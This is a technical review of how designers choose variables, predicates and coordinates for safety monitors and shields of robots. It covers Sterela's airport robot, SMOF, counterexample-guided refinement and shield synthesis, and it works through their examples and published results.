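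The third reason is easy to overlook because such a variable need not appear in the wording of the rule. Sterela's airport robot must not enter certain parts of the airfield. The obvious variable is the robot's distance from the prohibited zone, classed as inside, close or far. The only intervention available is a full stop. Masson could not describe a stop as "the distance stays the same", because a robot driving parallel to the edge of the zone also keeps its distance. Masson therefore needed speed as a second variable, with the values "stopped" and "moving". A full stop sets the speed to "stopped", and a physical constraint states that the distance cannot change while the robot stands still.

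Even with this variable, SMOF found no universally permissive strategy. Once the monitor has stopped the robot near the zone, the robot can't drive away. Masson settled for the weaker requirement, so a person has to move the robot and restart it.

Machin and colleagues give an example of the fourth reason. When the Kuka robot carries boxes on its base, it must stay below a lower speed limit so that the boxes don't slide off. With only box presence and speed in the model, a box could appear on the base at any moment. The monitor would have to enforce the lower limit even when the base was empty, and SMOF found no strategy. The researchers then added the state of the gripper (open, closed and empty, or closed around a box) and the constraint that a box can arrive on the base only from the gripper. With these additions, SMOF found 32 strategies, one of which used only the brakes.

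The new constraint holds only if the workers cooperate. Machin and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor gives no protection when somebody breaks the rules by putting a box on the robot by hand. A false constraint is as dangerous as the missing moves in the corridor example, whereas omitting a true one can only make the monitor less permissive. So a designer can add variables fairly freely, but should add a constraint only after checking that it holds where the robot will work.

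### The Sterela airport robot

Airports have to measure the brightness of their runway lights regularly, usually between one and four in the morning. Sterela's prototype does this with a light sensor on an arm at the side of a four-wheeled platform. The sensor passes 15 to 20 cm above the lamps at up to 1.4 m/s. An operator supervises the robot from the end of the runway but can't see it in the dark.

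The hazard analysis covered five use cases with 24 conditions and 47 messages, which gave 1,623 possible deviations. The analysts found a meaningful interpretation for 226 of them and assigned a severity above zero to 97. In one of these, the operator loads the wrong map and the robot plans a route through a prohibited area. The 97 deviations were grouped into ten hazards. Operating rules address five, for instance by having the control tower confirm which runway the robot will check, and the mechanical design addresses one. The monitor has to cover the other four: dangerous speed, failure to clear the runway in an emergency, entry into a prohibited zone, and collision.

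Other robots show a similar narrowing. In Guiochet's three projects, analysts considered 993, 1,694 and 2,520 deviations in the use cases and messages, and ended up with 16, 21 and 28 hazards. Each study took one person less than half a month. *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, by Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), reports 100 deviations of non-zero severity for the Kuka robot and 13 invariants, seven of which the monitor could enforce. These numbers are the best argument for the hazard-first view, since a robot can go wrong in thousands of ways but describing the resulting harm takes far fewer distinctions.

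The collision rule was by far the hardest. The platform originally had two laser scanners near the ground, which detected obstacles but not their height, so a lamp and a person standing beside the platform had the same label. If the monitor kept all obstacles away from the sensor arm, the robot could not measure any lamps, and if it let them all come close, the arm could hit somebody. The designers had to split "obstacle" into "low obstacle" (up to about 20 cm, short enough to pass under the arm) and "high obstacle". This required a third laser scanner, on the arm. An obstacle is low if a lower scanner detects it and the upper one doesn't.

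The split let the monitor detect the wanted situation, but a full stop was still the only intervention, and the robot can't measure the lamps if it stops at each one. After several rounds of discussion with Sterela's engineers, Masson added a second intervention that keeps the robot from steering further to the right, towards the lamps. The monitor could then stop the robot for high obstacles and only restrict its steering for low ones. This assumes that low obstacles don't move, which is true of lamps but would not be true of a hare on the runway.

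Masson first modelled a single obstacle, using its position relative to the robot, its height, and whether the robot was moving. The model had 16 warning states, and SMOF found a strategy that was safe and permissive. But a real robot may meet several obstacles at once, and a wall can be both in front of it and beside it. Masson therefore replaced the coordinates with five zones on and around the platform, each empty or occupied.

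The zones record obstacle height only where it affects the robot's response. To the front and left, any obstacle stops the robot, so "occupied" is enough. In the outermost zone on the right, low obstacles are harmless and count as "empty". Only the two zones closest to the path of the lamps have three values: empty, low obstacles only, and at least one high obstacle. Together with "stopped" and "moving", this gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 144 combinations. Recording height in all four zones around the platform would have given 324.

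The automatic search failed even on this small model, which has 94 warning states. The collision rule makes 48 of the 144 combinations catastrophic. Of the other 96, all but the two in which every zone is empty can lead to a collision in the next step. In each warning state, the monitor can use neither intervention, either one, or both, so there are up to four options per state. Before any pruning, this gives 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible strategies for the first model and 4⁹⁴, or about 4 × 10⁵⁶, for the second.

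SMOF discards large groups of strategies at a time, but its more thorough search still could not finish the second model in a realistic time. A faster mode finished in four minutes and found nothing, because it can discard valid strategies when an intervention depends on the previous state. Masson then wrote a strategy by hand, based on the solution for the single obstacle. It has two rules:

- Stop if any zone contains a high obstacle or one of unknown height.
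- Restrict steering to the right if either of the two three-valued zones contains only low obstacles.

NuSMV, the model checker on which SMOF relies, confirmed that this strategy is safe and universally permissive.

The failure is stronger evidence of a problem with the search than with the vocabulary. Eight true-or-false propositions are enough to describe the zones and the robot's movement, and checking one strategy on a model of this size was easy. The backward calculation for shields avoids a search through whole strategies, but it doesn't test whether the robot can still reach every useful state. According to Masson, the LAAS researchers also tried a method based on game theory and dropped it because of its performance. The Sterela case shows that a small vocabulary can keep a rule simple enough for a person to write and a computer to check, but not that a computer can find the rule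 unaided.

### Combining rules that divide the same quantity differently

SMOF models each invariant separately, and two models may divide the same quantity in different ways. Sterela's speed rule has three classes of speed: below the margin, within it, and at or above the maximum. The collision rule only distinguishes "stopped" from "moving". To check the rules together, the designer takes all the thresholds from both models, as Machin and colleagues recommend. For the Sterela robot, the result is four classes:

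| Combined class | In the speed rule | In the collision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | below the margin | stopped |
| Moving, below the margin | below the margin | moving |
| Within the margin | within the margin | moving |
| Maximum speed or more | at or above the maximum | moving |

Treating the two versions of speed as unrelated would give six combinations, including a robot that is stationary and speeding at once. Merging the two versions removes the two impossible combinations.

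The model checker then checks for conflicts, such as one rule making the robot brake while another makes it accelerate. Some conflicts don't appear in such a simple model, so the designer also has to list the interventions that must never coincide. Permissiveness also needs retesting, because an intervention triggered by one rule may cut off states that another rule left reachable. Sterela's four strategies passed these checks.

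### What the standards supply

Engineers can take some thresholds from a standard instead of deriving them. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which was revised in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that robot applications must have a reduced-speed function limited to at most 250 mm/s. The second part of the standard also limits the pressure and force of contact between a robot and a person, and distinguishes contact that traps a part of the body from contact that only pushes it away. Each safety function has a default level of reliability, which a designer may change after a more thorough risk assessment. Since 7 September 2026, European authorities have presumed that a robot built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

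A designer in a factory could therefore define *fast* as "above 0.25 m/s" and cite the standard as the reason. For many other robots this isn't possible. The second part of the standard excludes household products and service robots to which the public has access (ISO, 2025), so it doesn't apply to the mug robot. It also doesn't cover hazards from the movement of a mobile platform carrying a robot arm, including those from the Kuka robot's driving. The Sterela robot measures lamps at up to 1.4 m/s, more than five times the reduced-speed limit. Sterela calculated its own stopping threshold, assuming that pedestrians on the runway walk at about 5 km/h and that vehicles stay away.

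Standards can justify a number once the designer has decided what to measure, but they don't establish that a lamp and a leg need different labels.

### What the analysts may overlook

A vocabulary derived from a list of hazards has no symbols for hazards missing from the list. Guiochet accepts that no single technique finds them all. The evidence that HAZOP-UML finds most of them comes mainly from the walking aid. There it identified every hazard from an earlier workshop between a safety analyst and robotics experts, along with several new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The comparison is encouraging, but it can't reveal hazards that both methods missed. Guiochet also points out that the diagrams leave out the conditions in which the robot works, such as how bright the room is.

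The results also depend on who does the analysis, so it is not a mechanical procedure. Guiochet's figures include two studies of factory robots with an arm on a mobile Kuka base. An engineer found a meaningful interpretation for 768 of 1,694 deviations (45%) in the first study, and a doctoral student did so for 152 of 2,520 (6%) in the second. The lower percentage doesn't prove that the student was careless, because the robots' tasks were not identical and the second study ended with more hazards than the first.

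Hazard analysis may be harder still for robots that are in constant contact with people. In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021) argue that these robots' tasks have so many dimensions, and people's behaviour is so uncertain, that HAZOP and similar methods cannot easily cover all safety issues within a reasonable time and cost.

Even with a complete list of hazards, engineers must still turn each one into an invariant, and Masson notes that no method exists for this. For example, one hazard was that the robot might fail to clear the runway before an emergency landing. Sterela first planned for the robot to drive itself away, but nobody could guarantee that its battery, navigation and motors would all work at that moment. The engineers then decided that the operator should fetch it, which requires knowing where it is. Since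 the robot reports its position by radio, the final invariant was that it must not move while communication is down. The monitor reads the time since contact was lost and whether the robot is moving, neither of which appears in the original hazard.

Other engineers might have arrived at a different rule, and the same laboratory has published two versions. LAAS-CNRS's *Case studies* lists an invariant that the robot must not travel a long distance while communication is broken. This version allows some movement and would require measuring the distance travelled. The page also includes a rule that the robot must not fall, which is not among the four invariants in Masson's thesis. Hazard analysis therefore narrows the choice of vocabulary considerably but does not settle it.

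The advantage of this view is that every symbol has a documented reason, which a reviewer can dispute. A reviewer who doubts that the Sterela robot needs to know the height of obstacles can trace the proposition back to the lamps and see which rule would fail without it. Schirmer (2026) takes a related approach to drones and other autonomous vehicles, showing how aviation safety documents map to monitors.

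SMOF exposes only some of the mistakes. When the vocabulary could not distinguish a lamp from a person, no strategy allowed the robot to work, so the engineers looked for the cause. If the analysis misses a hazard, the search still succeeds, the model checker confirms the strategy, and the robot does its job until the accident happens. Masson leaves the choice of new variables after a failed search to experts, because a new variable may require a new sensor. Methods that derive predicates from counterexamples try to automate part of that choice.

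## The view that counterexamples should decide which predicates to add

When no strategy let the airport robot do its work, Sterela's engineers had to discover themselves that it needed information about the height of obstacles. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, searches for such distinctions automatically. It starts with the few predicates in the rule and solves the resulting game. If the robot loses, the procedure checks whether the real robot could lose the same way. A defeat that is possible only in the model is a spurious counterexample. It arises because some cell mixes states that behave differently, so the procedure adds a predicate that separates them and solves the game again.

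### The loop applied to the mug robot

Suppose the mug robot is travelling at full speed, 5 m from the nearest person. The designer has supplied only the two predicates in the rule, "distance below 1 m" and "speed above 0.3 m/s", so the abstraction has four cells, one for each label. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Solve the game. The robot starts in the cell {fast} and loses. That cell also contains states in which the robot is at full speed 1.5 m from a person, where braking comes too late.
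2. Test the opponent's strategy on the real starting state. From 5 m away, a person can come no closer than 4 m in one step, so the strategy is spurious.
3. Work out which states do allow the opponent's move. If the robot brakes, it can break the rule in the next step only if the person is less than 2 m away and the robot is at full speed. This gives two new predicates, "distance below 2 m" and "full speed".
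4. Solve the game again. The four predicates divide the states into three distances and three speeds, which are exactly the nine cells that the designer chose by hand. The robot now starts in the cell for full speed and a distant person, and can brake in time.

The rule has not changed. The automaton still reads only *near* and *fast*, and the new predicates only divide the abstraction into smaller cells.

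The loop stops as soon as the robot can avoid losing, which may be too soon. If the robot had started slowly, it could have won with the original four cells by staying slow forever, and the loop would have added no predicates. A designer who wants a faster robot has to include that in the rule, for example by forbidding the robot to stay slow for two steps in a row while nobody is within 3 m.

### From programs to games

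The method comes from software and hardware verification. In 1997, Graf and Saïdi described predicate abstraction, which treats program states as one if they agree on every predicate in a list. The hard part was finding a good list. In their 2000 paper *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues used the failures of one abstraction to construct the next.

Their simplest example is a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. If the model merges green and yellow into a state called "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself. The model then allows the light to stay on "go" and never return to red, which the real light cannot do. Splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes this false counterexample.

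Another of their examples shows why it is hard to choose the best split. A cell contains the states 7, 8 and 9. The system can reach only state 9, but only state 7 leads to the next cell on the path. The model therefore contains a path that does not exist in the system, and the refinement must separate 7 from 9 to remove it. State 8 can go with either, because it is unreachable and does not lead to the next cell. When there are many such states, how they are grouped affects the size of the model. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the smallest refinement is NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm for it is known, so they use a fast rule of thumb instead.

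The new method found a previously unnoticed error in a Fujitsu multimedia processor, an industrial design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells). Two existing model checkers could not handle the design. The new method left out 144 variables at the start and needed three refinement steps.

These methods check a finished system, for which a counterexample is a single run. A shield involves a game, so a counterexample must give the opponent an answer to everything the robot might do. *Counterexample-guided Control* (Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar, 2003) therefore uses whole strategies as counterexamples. For a safety rule, such a strategy is a finite tree with a branch for every robot action and the opponent's reply to each.

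Dahrendorf's *Summary* (2008), a handout on that paper, explains how to test the tree. The procedure works from the leaves to the root, finding the real states in each cell from which the opponent can win. If none remain at the root, the counterexample is spurious, and the procedure splits the cells in the tree accordingly.

As in the earlier shields, the opponent may use any move available in at least one state of a cell, while the robot may use only actions available in every state of the cell. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) applies the same principle to games with chance and rewards. It gives each cell the lowest reward of any state in it, so a plan that collects enough reward in the model collects at least as much in reality.

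### How the procedure computes a predicate

One source of new predicates is the precondition, the set of states from which a given step could lead to a given result. Fu, Dimitrova and Topcu (2014), in *Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis*, describe a robot at x = 4 that can move exactly 2 units to the left and must not touch a wall at x ≤ −1. If "x ≤ −1" is the only predicate about the left side, the model cannot distinguish x = 4 from x = 0, so a single step to the left appears to risk a collision. After the step, the robot's position is x − 2. It hits the wall if

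x − 2 ≤ −1, that is, if x ≤ 1.

The procedure adds "x ≤ 1". This predicate is false at x = 4, and the false alarm disappears.

Another step back gives x ≤ 3, and one more x ≤ 5. The series must end if the system has finitely many states, because no cell can be smaller than a single state. With infinitely many states, it may never end. *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* (2026) notes that refinement may not terminate when a winning strategy needs loops of unlimited length. A designer must therefore limit the time or the number of predicates, and decide what to do with an unfinished shield.

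The other source of predicates is the Craig interpolant. Suppose the opponent's strategy has one branch that works only if the robot moves up by 1 unit and ends at y ≥ 4, and another that works only if the robot started at y ≤ 1. Each branch is possible on its own, but the strategy is spurious because both must work from the same starting position, and the first requires the robot to start at y ≥ 3.

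A Craig interpolant of two contradictory formulas is a third formula that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and mentions only quantities that appear in both. Rümmer (2026), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, shows how to obtain one for linear inequalities by adding them up until they yield an impossible statement. Let y be the starting position and z the position after the move. The calculation has three steps:

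1. The first branch states that z − 4 ≥ 0 and that y + 1 − z ≥ 0. Their sum is y − 3 ≥ 0.
2. The second branch states that 1 − y ≥ 0.
3. Adding this to the previous sum gives −2 ≥ 0, which is false.

The interpolant is y ≥ 3, the part contributed by the first branch. The position z had to cancel out because the second branch does not mention it. Adding the predicate "y ≥ 3" puts the two starting positions in different cells.

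The answer isn't unique, since "y ≥ 2" would also separate the branches. The designer gets whichever threshold the solver's proof produces, and the next round of the loop may need a different one. But Rümmer points out that interpolants taken from proofs contain only the variables that the proof used. A solver that rules out a collision without using the weight of the mug will not produce a predicate about weight.

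For a path of several steps, the solver can produce an interpolant for each point along the path. Adding all of these as predicates rules out that counterexample, but similar paths of other lengths may remain and need further rounds of refinement.

### Sensors that miss every other reading

Fu and colleagues used both sources of predicates in a simulated floor plan with two rooms and a door between them. The robot moves exactly 2 units left or right, but between 1 and 1.5 units up or down. It has to reach the second room and stay there while avoiding the walls and two moving obstacles. The designers know which parts of the floor the obstacles keep to, but not exactly how they will move.

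The robot's sensor gives an exact value for its vertical position y only at every other step. In between, the robot tracks the lowest and highest values that y could have. In a harder version, the robot also sees each obstacle from only one of the two rooms. The loop found a winning strategy in both versions.

| What the robot cannot see | Rounds of refinement | Final predicates | Abstract states | Computing time |
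|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its vertical position at every other step | 17 | 45 | 2,516 | 5.8 minutes |
| As above, and each obstacle from one of the rooms | 21 | 60 | 8,855 | about 30 minutes |

The first version started with 11 predicates, taken from the rule, the sensor model and the robot's four moves, and the loop added an average of two per round. 45 predicates could combine in about 35 trillion ways, but the game had only 2,516 states. The harder version needed a third more predicates, but it had 3.5 times as many states and took about five times as long.

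The final list also served as a specification for the sensors. Every number in it has at most one decimal place, as in "y ≥ 2.5", so Fu and colleagues conclude that a sensor only needs to measure reliably to one decimal place. No predicate uses the highest possible value of y, so the robot does not need to track it. The vertical position of one of the obstacles was also unnecessary.

The precision of these thresholds comes from the numbers in the model. The list contains y ≤ −4, the lower wall. The longest downward step is 1.5 units, and the list also contains y ≤ −2.5 and y ≤ −1, which are one and two such steps above the wall. If the longest step had been 1.37 units, the same calculation would have produced thresholds with two decimal places. A designer should therefore check that the model's step sizes are accurate before ordering a sensor to match these thresholds.

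The loop can also show whether a new sensor would help. If the robot loses and the counterexample is real, Fu and colleagues run the loop again, assuming the robot can see everything. If it still loses, no sensor can help, and the designer has to change the robot's actions or the rule. If it wins, the robot should measure the previously hidden quantities that appear in the predicates. This automates part of the diagnosis that Masson left to experts. For the Sterela robot, the loop might have produced a predicate about the height of obstacles, but only if somebody had already included height in the model as a hidden quantity.

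The study covers two versions of one small floor plan and includes no comparison of the result with a handwritten list. Some of the predicates are redundant in practice, such as "y < 1.5" and "y ≤ 1.5", which differ only at y = 1.5. A reviewer can trace each symbol in a SMOF model to a hazard, but would find it much harder to explain why a particular threshold appears in a list of 60 computed ones.

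### Refinement while the robot is still learning

Fu and colleagues assume a complete model of how the robot and the obstacles can move, but Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, start without one. Their program explores the environment and discovers that a state is unsafe only by entering it. It covers the unsafe states found so far with boxes and treats everything outside the boxes as safe. When a state it classed as safe turns out to be unsafe, the program splits the box around that state.

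Here the program instead uses counterexamples to train the learner. If violations become too frequent, it computes small parts of the model in which the learner is likely to break the rule, and uses them as practice simulations. The learner receives a penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe state in the simulation, which makes it less likely to repeat the mistake in the real environment. Unlike a shield, this method never forbids an action.

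Ji and Filieri warn that repeated splitting can break the model into so many fragments that computing counterexamples becomes impractical. They therefore merge some neighbouring boxes back together. Two boxes qualify if both are safe or both are unsafe, and if each action leads from either box to the safe and unsafe regions with nearly the same probabilities (within 0.01 in most of their tests). Large safe areas merge into a few big cells, while the cells near known dangers stay small. A grid world with 3,200 states shrank to 30 abstract states, and a continuous model of a Mars rover's terrain shrank to 149.

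The boxes also have a minimum size, which limits fragmentation but can restrict movement. If a safe gap between two unsafe areas is narrower than the smallest box, the model may still classify the gap as unsafe even after the learner has passed through it.

In all four test environments, the method raised the share of training episodes without a violation. It rose from 0.30 to 0.57 in the grid world and from 0.68 to 0.78 for the Mars rover. Ji and Filieri report that violations fell by an average of 40.3% compared with standard learning, but that figure is the average relative increase in the share of episodes without a violation. The same results give an average fall in violations of about 29%. The average reward rose slightly in three environments but fell from 0.95 to 0.86 for the rover.

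These results show that a program can refine its cells during learning without losing much performance. But the program adds each new box only after a violation, so it hasn't been shown to refine them safely from the start. Violations are acceptable in a simulator, but not in a kitchen with people in it.

### Fixed regions or local predicates

Some researchers avoid splitting cells. DeCastro, Raman and Kress-Gazit, in *Dynamics-Driven Adaptive Abstraction for Reactive High-Level Mission and Motion Planning*, object that repeated splitting can add variables without limit, making a plan ever harder to compute. They keep a fixed map of regions and correct only what the model assumes about moves between them.

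In the first model, the robot can go directly from each region to any neighbouring one. The procedure computes a plan and tries to construct a motion controller for each step. If the robot cannot turn sharply enough to make a move directly, the procedure records which other regions the robot may pass through on the way. If no controller works, the procedure deletes the move from the model.

CEGAR removes moves that exist only in the model, whereas DeCastro and colleagues also add moves that the model had left out. Missing moves are the more dangerous fault, because they can make an unsafe plan appear safe.

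The method was tested on a simulated robot that inspects four targets on a map of nine regions. The robot drives at constant speed and cannot turn on the spot, so it has to circle through a neighbouring region to remain at the first target. The procedure took 57 minutes, most of it spent on the motion controllers.

Although the map stayed the same, the vocabulary did not. Whether the robot can make a turn depends on where it has come from, so the procedure had to add propositions that record the previous region. Each one made the plan slower to compute:

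| Memory propositions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to compute a plan (seconds) | under 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 9.3 | 31.1 | 80.3 |

DeCastro and colleagues consider the increase small compared with the total time, and in this example it is. But from the second proposition onwards, each one multiplied the time by about 2.7 on average. The method adds at most one proposition for each region, and if the growth continued at that rate, a single plan with nine of them would take more than an hour to compute. A fixed map therefore limits the number of extra propositions, but planning with that many could still take too long.

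Supporters of refinement say they can also limit growth by using a predicate only where it makes a difference. In software, Rümmer explains, lazy abstraction builds the model only as far as the search needs it, and many tools keep a separate list of predicates for each location in a program. Chatterjee and colleagues do something similar in games, adding detail only at the states where a plan needs it.

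Using a separate list of predicates for each room can greatly reduce the number of combinations. Suppose the mug robot works in ten rooms, each of which needs five predicates of its own. A single list of fifty predicates allows 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations, while ten separate lists allow 10 × 2⁵ = 320. The reduction is smaller if the rooms need many of the same predicates, for example if the robot has to remember in the hallway what it picked up in the kitchen.

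A solver described in *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (2016) uses the results of the game to decide where to refine. It leaves out some variables and classifies each state as winning if the controller can win even when the missing variables take their worst values, losing if it cannot win even when they take their best, and unknown otherwise. The solver then adds variables at the edge of the set of winning states.

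The same classification would help a designer who wants a shield to be permissive as well as safe. The designer could keep refining until few states remain unknown, rather than stopping at the first successful strategy. In the corridor, the designer would then refine only between 0.5 m and the point from which the robot may advance, and could leave the remaining four metres in one cell.

Fu and colleagues also regard lazy abstraction as the most practical next step, because their models grow quickly when the robot has to reason about what it cannot see. Lazy abstraction would let a designer specify a precise sensor for one part of a building and a cheap one for another.

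*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems* (2025) extends refinement to systems whose states are graphs. Two recent approaches to shielding still take the abstraction as given. Users of the tool by Brorholt and colleagues set the width of the cells themselves. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that the cells already form a valid abstraction of the environment when they prove that their shield is safe under unknown probabilities. A refinement loop could supply the cells in both cases, but it would require solving the game many times instead of once.

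### Harms that the loop cannot find

Every counterexample in the loop ends in a state that the rule already defines as unsafe. The loop can therefore correct an abstraction that is too coarse, but not a vocabulary that leaves out a harm.

Recording the tea's temperature in the model doesn't help the loop, just as it didn't help the mug robot's shield. A slow robot that spills boiling tea on somebody breaks no rule about *near* and *fast*, so the spill is never a counterexample, and nothing prompts the loop to add a predicate about temperature.

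Suppose the designer adds a rule that hot liquid must never touch a person, but the model contains no way for a mug to spill. The opponent then has no move that breaks the rule, so the loop reports success, perhaps in the first round, and the resulting shield does nothing to prevent a scald. Ji and Filieri's programs can learn of dangers that their model lacks, but only if somebody has already decided which states count as unsafe, and only by entering one of those states.

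For the same reason, the loop does not catch measurement errors that the model leaves out. Fu and colleagues' robot can cope with a sensor that misses every other reading because they included that limitation in the model. If the sensor's readings had also been off by half a unit, and the model had not included that error, the loop would have produced the same 45 predicates and the robot could have hit the wall.

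## The view that better measurements beat more symbols

Refinement adds thresholds to the quantities already measured. A third view is that the designer should first reconsider which quantities to measure, because one well-chosen measurement can replace many thresholds on a poor one.

A fixed margin is larger than a slow robot needs. Masson's method gives a margin of 1.26 m for a robot that moves at 1.4 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 1 m/s every second. The same robot needs only 6 cm to stop from 0.2 m/s. If the monitor distinguishes speeds up to 0.7 m/s from higher ones, the margin for the slower class falls to 39 cm. More classes would match the margin more closely to the robot's speed, but each class must use the stopping distance for its highest speed.

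The designer can instead combine the distance d and the speed v into one number, the clearance that would remain after an emergency stop:

c = d − (0.2v + v²/2).

The robot must start braking when c reaches zero. One threshold on c is exact at every speed, which no finite list of separate thresholds on d and v can be.

### A grid in different coordinates

In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt and colleagues apply this idea to whole shields. Their method has five steps:

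1. Choose a function f that converts the robot's ordinary state s into new coordinates f(s).
2. Lay a grid over the new coordinates and mark every cell that contains an unsafe state.
3. To find where action a leads from a cell C, convert C back into ordinary states, apply the usual equations of motion δ, and convert the results into the new coordinates. This gives f(δ(f⁻¹(C), a)), and the model includes a move to every cell that this set touches.
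4. Solve the safety game on these cells in the usual way.
5. While the robot runs, compute f(s) at each step and permit the actions that are safe in the cell containing it.

The equations of motion keep their original form, so the designer has to supply only f and its inverse. If f gives two different states the same coordinates, the inverse returns both, and the shield must be safe for both. A badly chosen f therefore restricts the robot's movement but keeps it safe, provided that the third step finds every possible move.

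In the paper's example, a point moves clockwise around a disc-shaped obstacle, covering 1.2 radians (about 69 degrees) per step. A grid divides the area into sixteen squares, each 1 unit wide, and the obstacle touches the four in the middle. Some states in each of the eight other squares along the sides lead into a middle square, so the calculation removes all eight. The point can reach a side square from each corner square, so the calculation removes the corners too, leaving no squares. No real path gets closer to the obstacle, but each square groups together states at different distances from it.

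Polar coordinates describe the point by its distance r from the centre and its angle. Since r never changes, the point moves only in angle, and no cell of the polar grid that is clear of the obstacle leads to one that touches it. The angle isn't necessary in this example, because the single proposition "r is smaller than the obstacle's radius" would separate the safe states from the unsafe ones exactly.

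### Three experiments

Brorholt and colleagues compared shields in the original and the new coordinates for three simulated systems. They also converted each shield into a decision tree, which gives the permitted actions after a series of threshold tests.

| System | New coordinates | Grid cells | Computing time | Nodes in the decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Angle and radius | 176,400 → 27,300 | 161 s → 10 s | 4,913 → 544 |
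| Bouncing ball | Energy and velocity | 520,000 → 650 | 19 min → 1.3 s | 940 → 49 |
| Cart-pole | Angle and offset from a fitted curve | 900 → 400 | 0.51 s → 0.24 s | 99 → 32 |

The satellite circles like the point but can also move inwards or outwards. It has to avoid several obstacles and stay within 2 units of the centre. Even with 176,400 cells, the shield in the original coordinates ruled out a wide area around the central obstacle where flying straight ahead is safe. The shield in polar coordinates did not rule out this extra area.

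In the second system, a controller has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it downwards, which works only at a height of 4 m or more. A ball of mass 1 kg at height p with velocity v has the energy

E = 9.81p + v²/2,

which stays constant while the ball is in free fall. Energy alone doesn't reveal whether the ball is high enough to hit, so the researchers added velocity, from which the height follows. Adding height instead of velocity failed completely, and every cell became unsafe. For example, a ball with an energy of 49.05 joules at a height of 4 m is moving at 4.4 m/s, but it could be rising or falling. Both pairs of coordinates contain energy and one of the original measurements, but only one pair keeps the direction of movement.

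These two transformations came from knowledge of physics. For the third system, a cart that balances a pole, the researchers knew of no useful quantity that stays constant. They began with 400 cells in the original coordinates, the pole's angle and its angular velocity. When run to completion, the calculation marked every cell as unsafe, but after three rounds it still showed the rough outline of a safe region, so they stopped it there. They then fitted a cubic curve midway between the region's upper and lower edges and replaced the angular velocity with its offset from that curve. With this coordinate, 400 cells were enough.

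The cart-pole result is the smallest saving in the table but the cleanest comparison, because 400 cells failed in one set of coordinates and succeeded in the other. The researchers chose the grid sizes behind the table's savings by eye, so that plots of the two shields looked alike, and neither shield in a pair is simply more permissive. The 800-fold reduction for the ball is therefore only rough. The ball's decision tree shrank 19-fold, which suggests that many of the 520,000 cells made distinctions the shield didn't use.

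The times are for simulating sample points in each cell. For the ball in its original coordinates, this took 19 minutes, while an earlier analysis with guaranteed bounds took 41 hours.

The new shields also helped the programs that learned under them. These are the results over 1,000 runs for programs that learned in the original coordinates:

| System | No shield | Shield in the original coordinates | Shield in the new coordinates |
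|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite (higher is better) | 1.123 | 0.786 | 1.499 |
| Bouncing ball (lower is better) | 39.897 | 37.607 | 36.593 |
| Cart-pole (lower is better) | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

The satellite collected fewer rewards under the original shield than without one, perhaps because the shield kept it out of a large area. Learning in the new coordinates as well brought no consistent benefit. Under the new shield, it lowered the satellite's score to 1.176 and raised the ball's cost to 39.099.

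### Comparisons as propositions

Linear temporal logic modulo theories lets a designer use measurements directly in a rule. Its propositions can be comparisons between numbers, so the stopping rule could be written as the single proposition 0.2v + v²/2 < d. The "theory" is the kind of arithmetic used, such as whole-number or real-number arithmetic.

Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023), in *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)*, show how to turn such rules into ordinary true-or-false ones. Suppose that at each step the surroundings choose a number x and the robot answers with a number y, under two rules:

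- If x < 2, then y > 1 at the next step.
- If x ≥ 2, then y < x at the same step.

The method replaces the comparisons x < 2, y > 1 and y < x with three Boolean propositions. If the robot could set the last two freely, it would make both true at every step and never break a rule. But the numbers don't allow every combination. If x and y are whole numbers, the robot has these options:

| Value of x | y > 1 and y < x | y > 1 and y ≥ x | y ≤ 1 and y < x | y ≤ 1 and y ≥ x |
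|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | impossible | possible | possible | possible |
| Exactly 2 | impossible | possible | possible | impossible |
| Above 2 | possible | possible | possible | impossible |

The method adds these restrictions to the rules as an extra formula, and an existing solver then solves the Boolean game. The robot loses here because, if the surroundings choose 0 and then 2, it needs a whole number above 1 and below 2. If y can be any real number, the robot can answer 1.5 every time and never lose. Both versions have the same rules and the same three symbols, and differ only in the resolution of the numbers.

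Rodríguez and Sánchez prove that a computer can always determine who wins if it can decide whether some values of one set of variables make a formula true for all values of another set. A computer can decide this for linear arithmetic on whole numbers and for polynomial arithmetic on real numbers. The stopping rule is of the second kind.

Symbols still multiply, however, because n comparisons give 2ⁿ combinations. A brute-force search has to examine every set of combinations, and there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such sets. Six comparisons give 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ sets. A faster version of the method uses each answer to rule out many other sets at once.

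This translation is quick on the published examples. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) report times between 2.9 and 7.4 seconds for sixteen specifications based on industrial ones. The largest has 19 variables and 36 comparisons. These times don't include solving the Boolean game.

Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) built shields from such rules in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*. On 13 specifications, their shields took an average of 0.157 milliseconds per step to compute a numerical output, compared with 0.557 milliseconds for an earlier method. These shields can also replace an unsafe number with the closest safe one. In one example, a program outputs 11 when the rules permit only 10, and the shield replaces it with 10.

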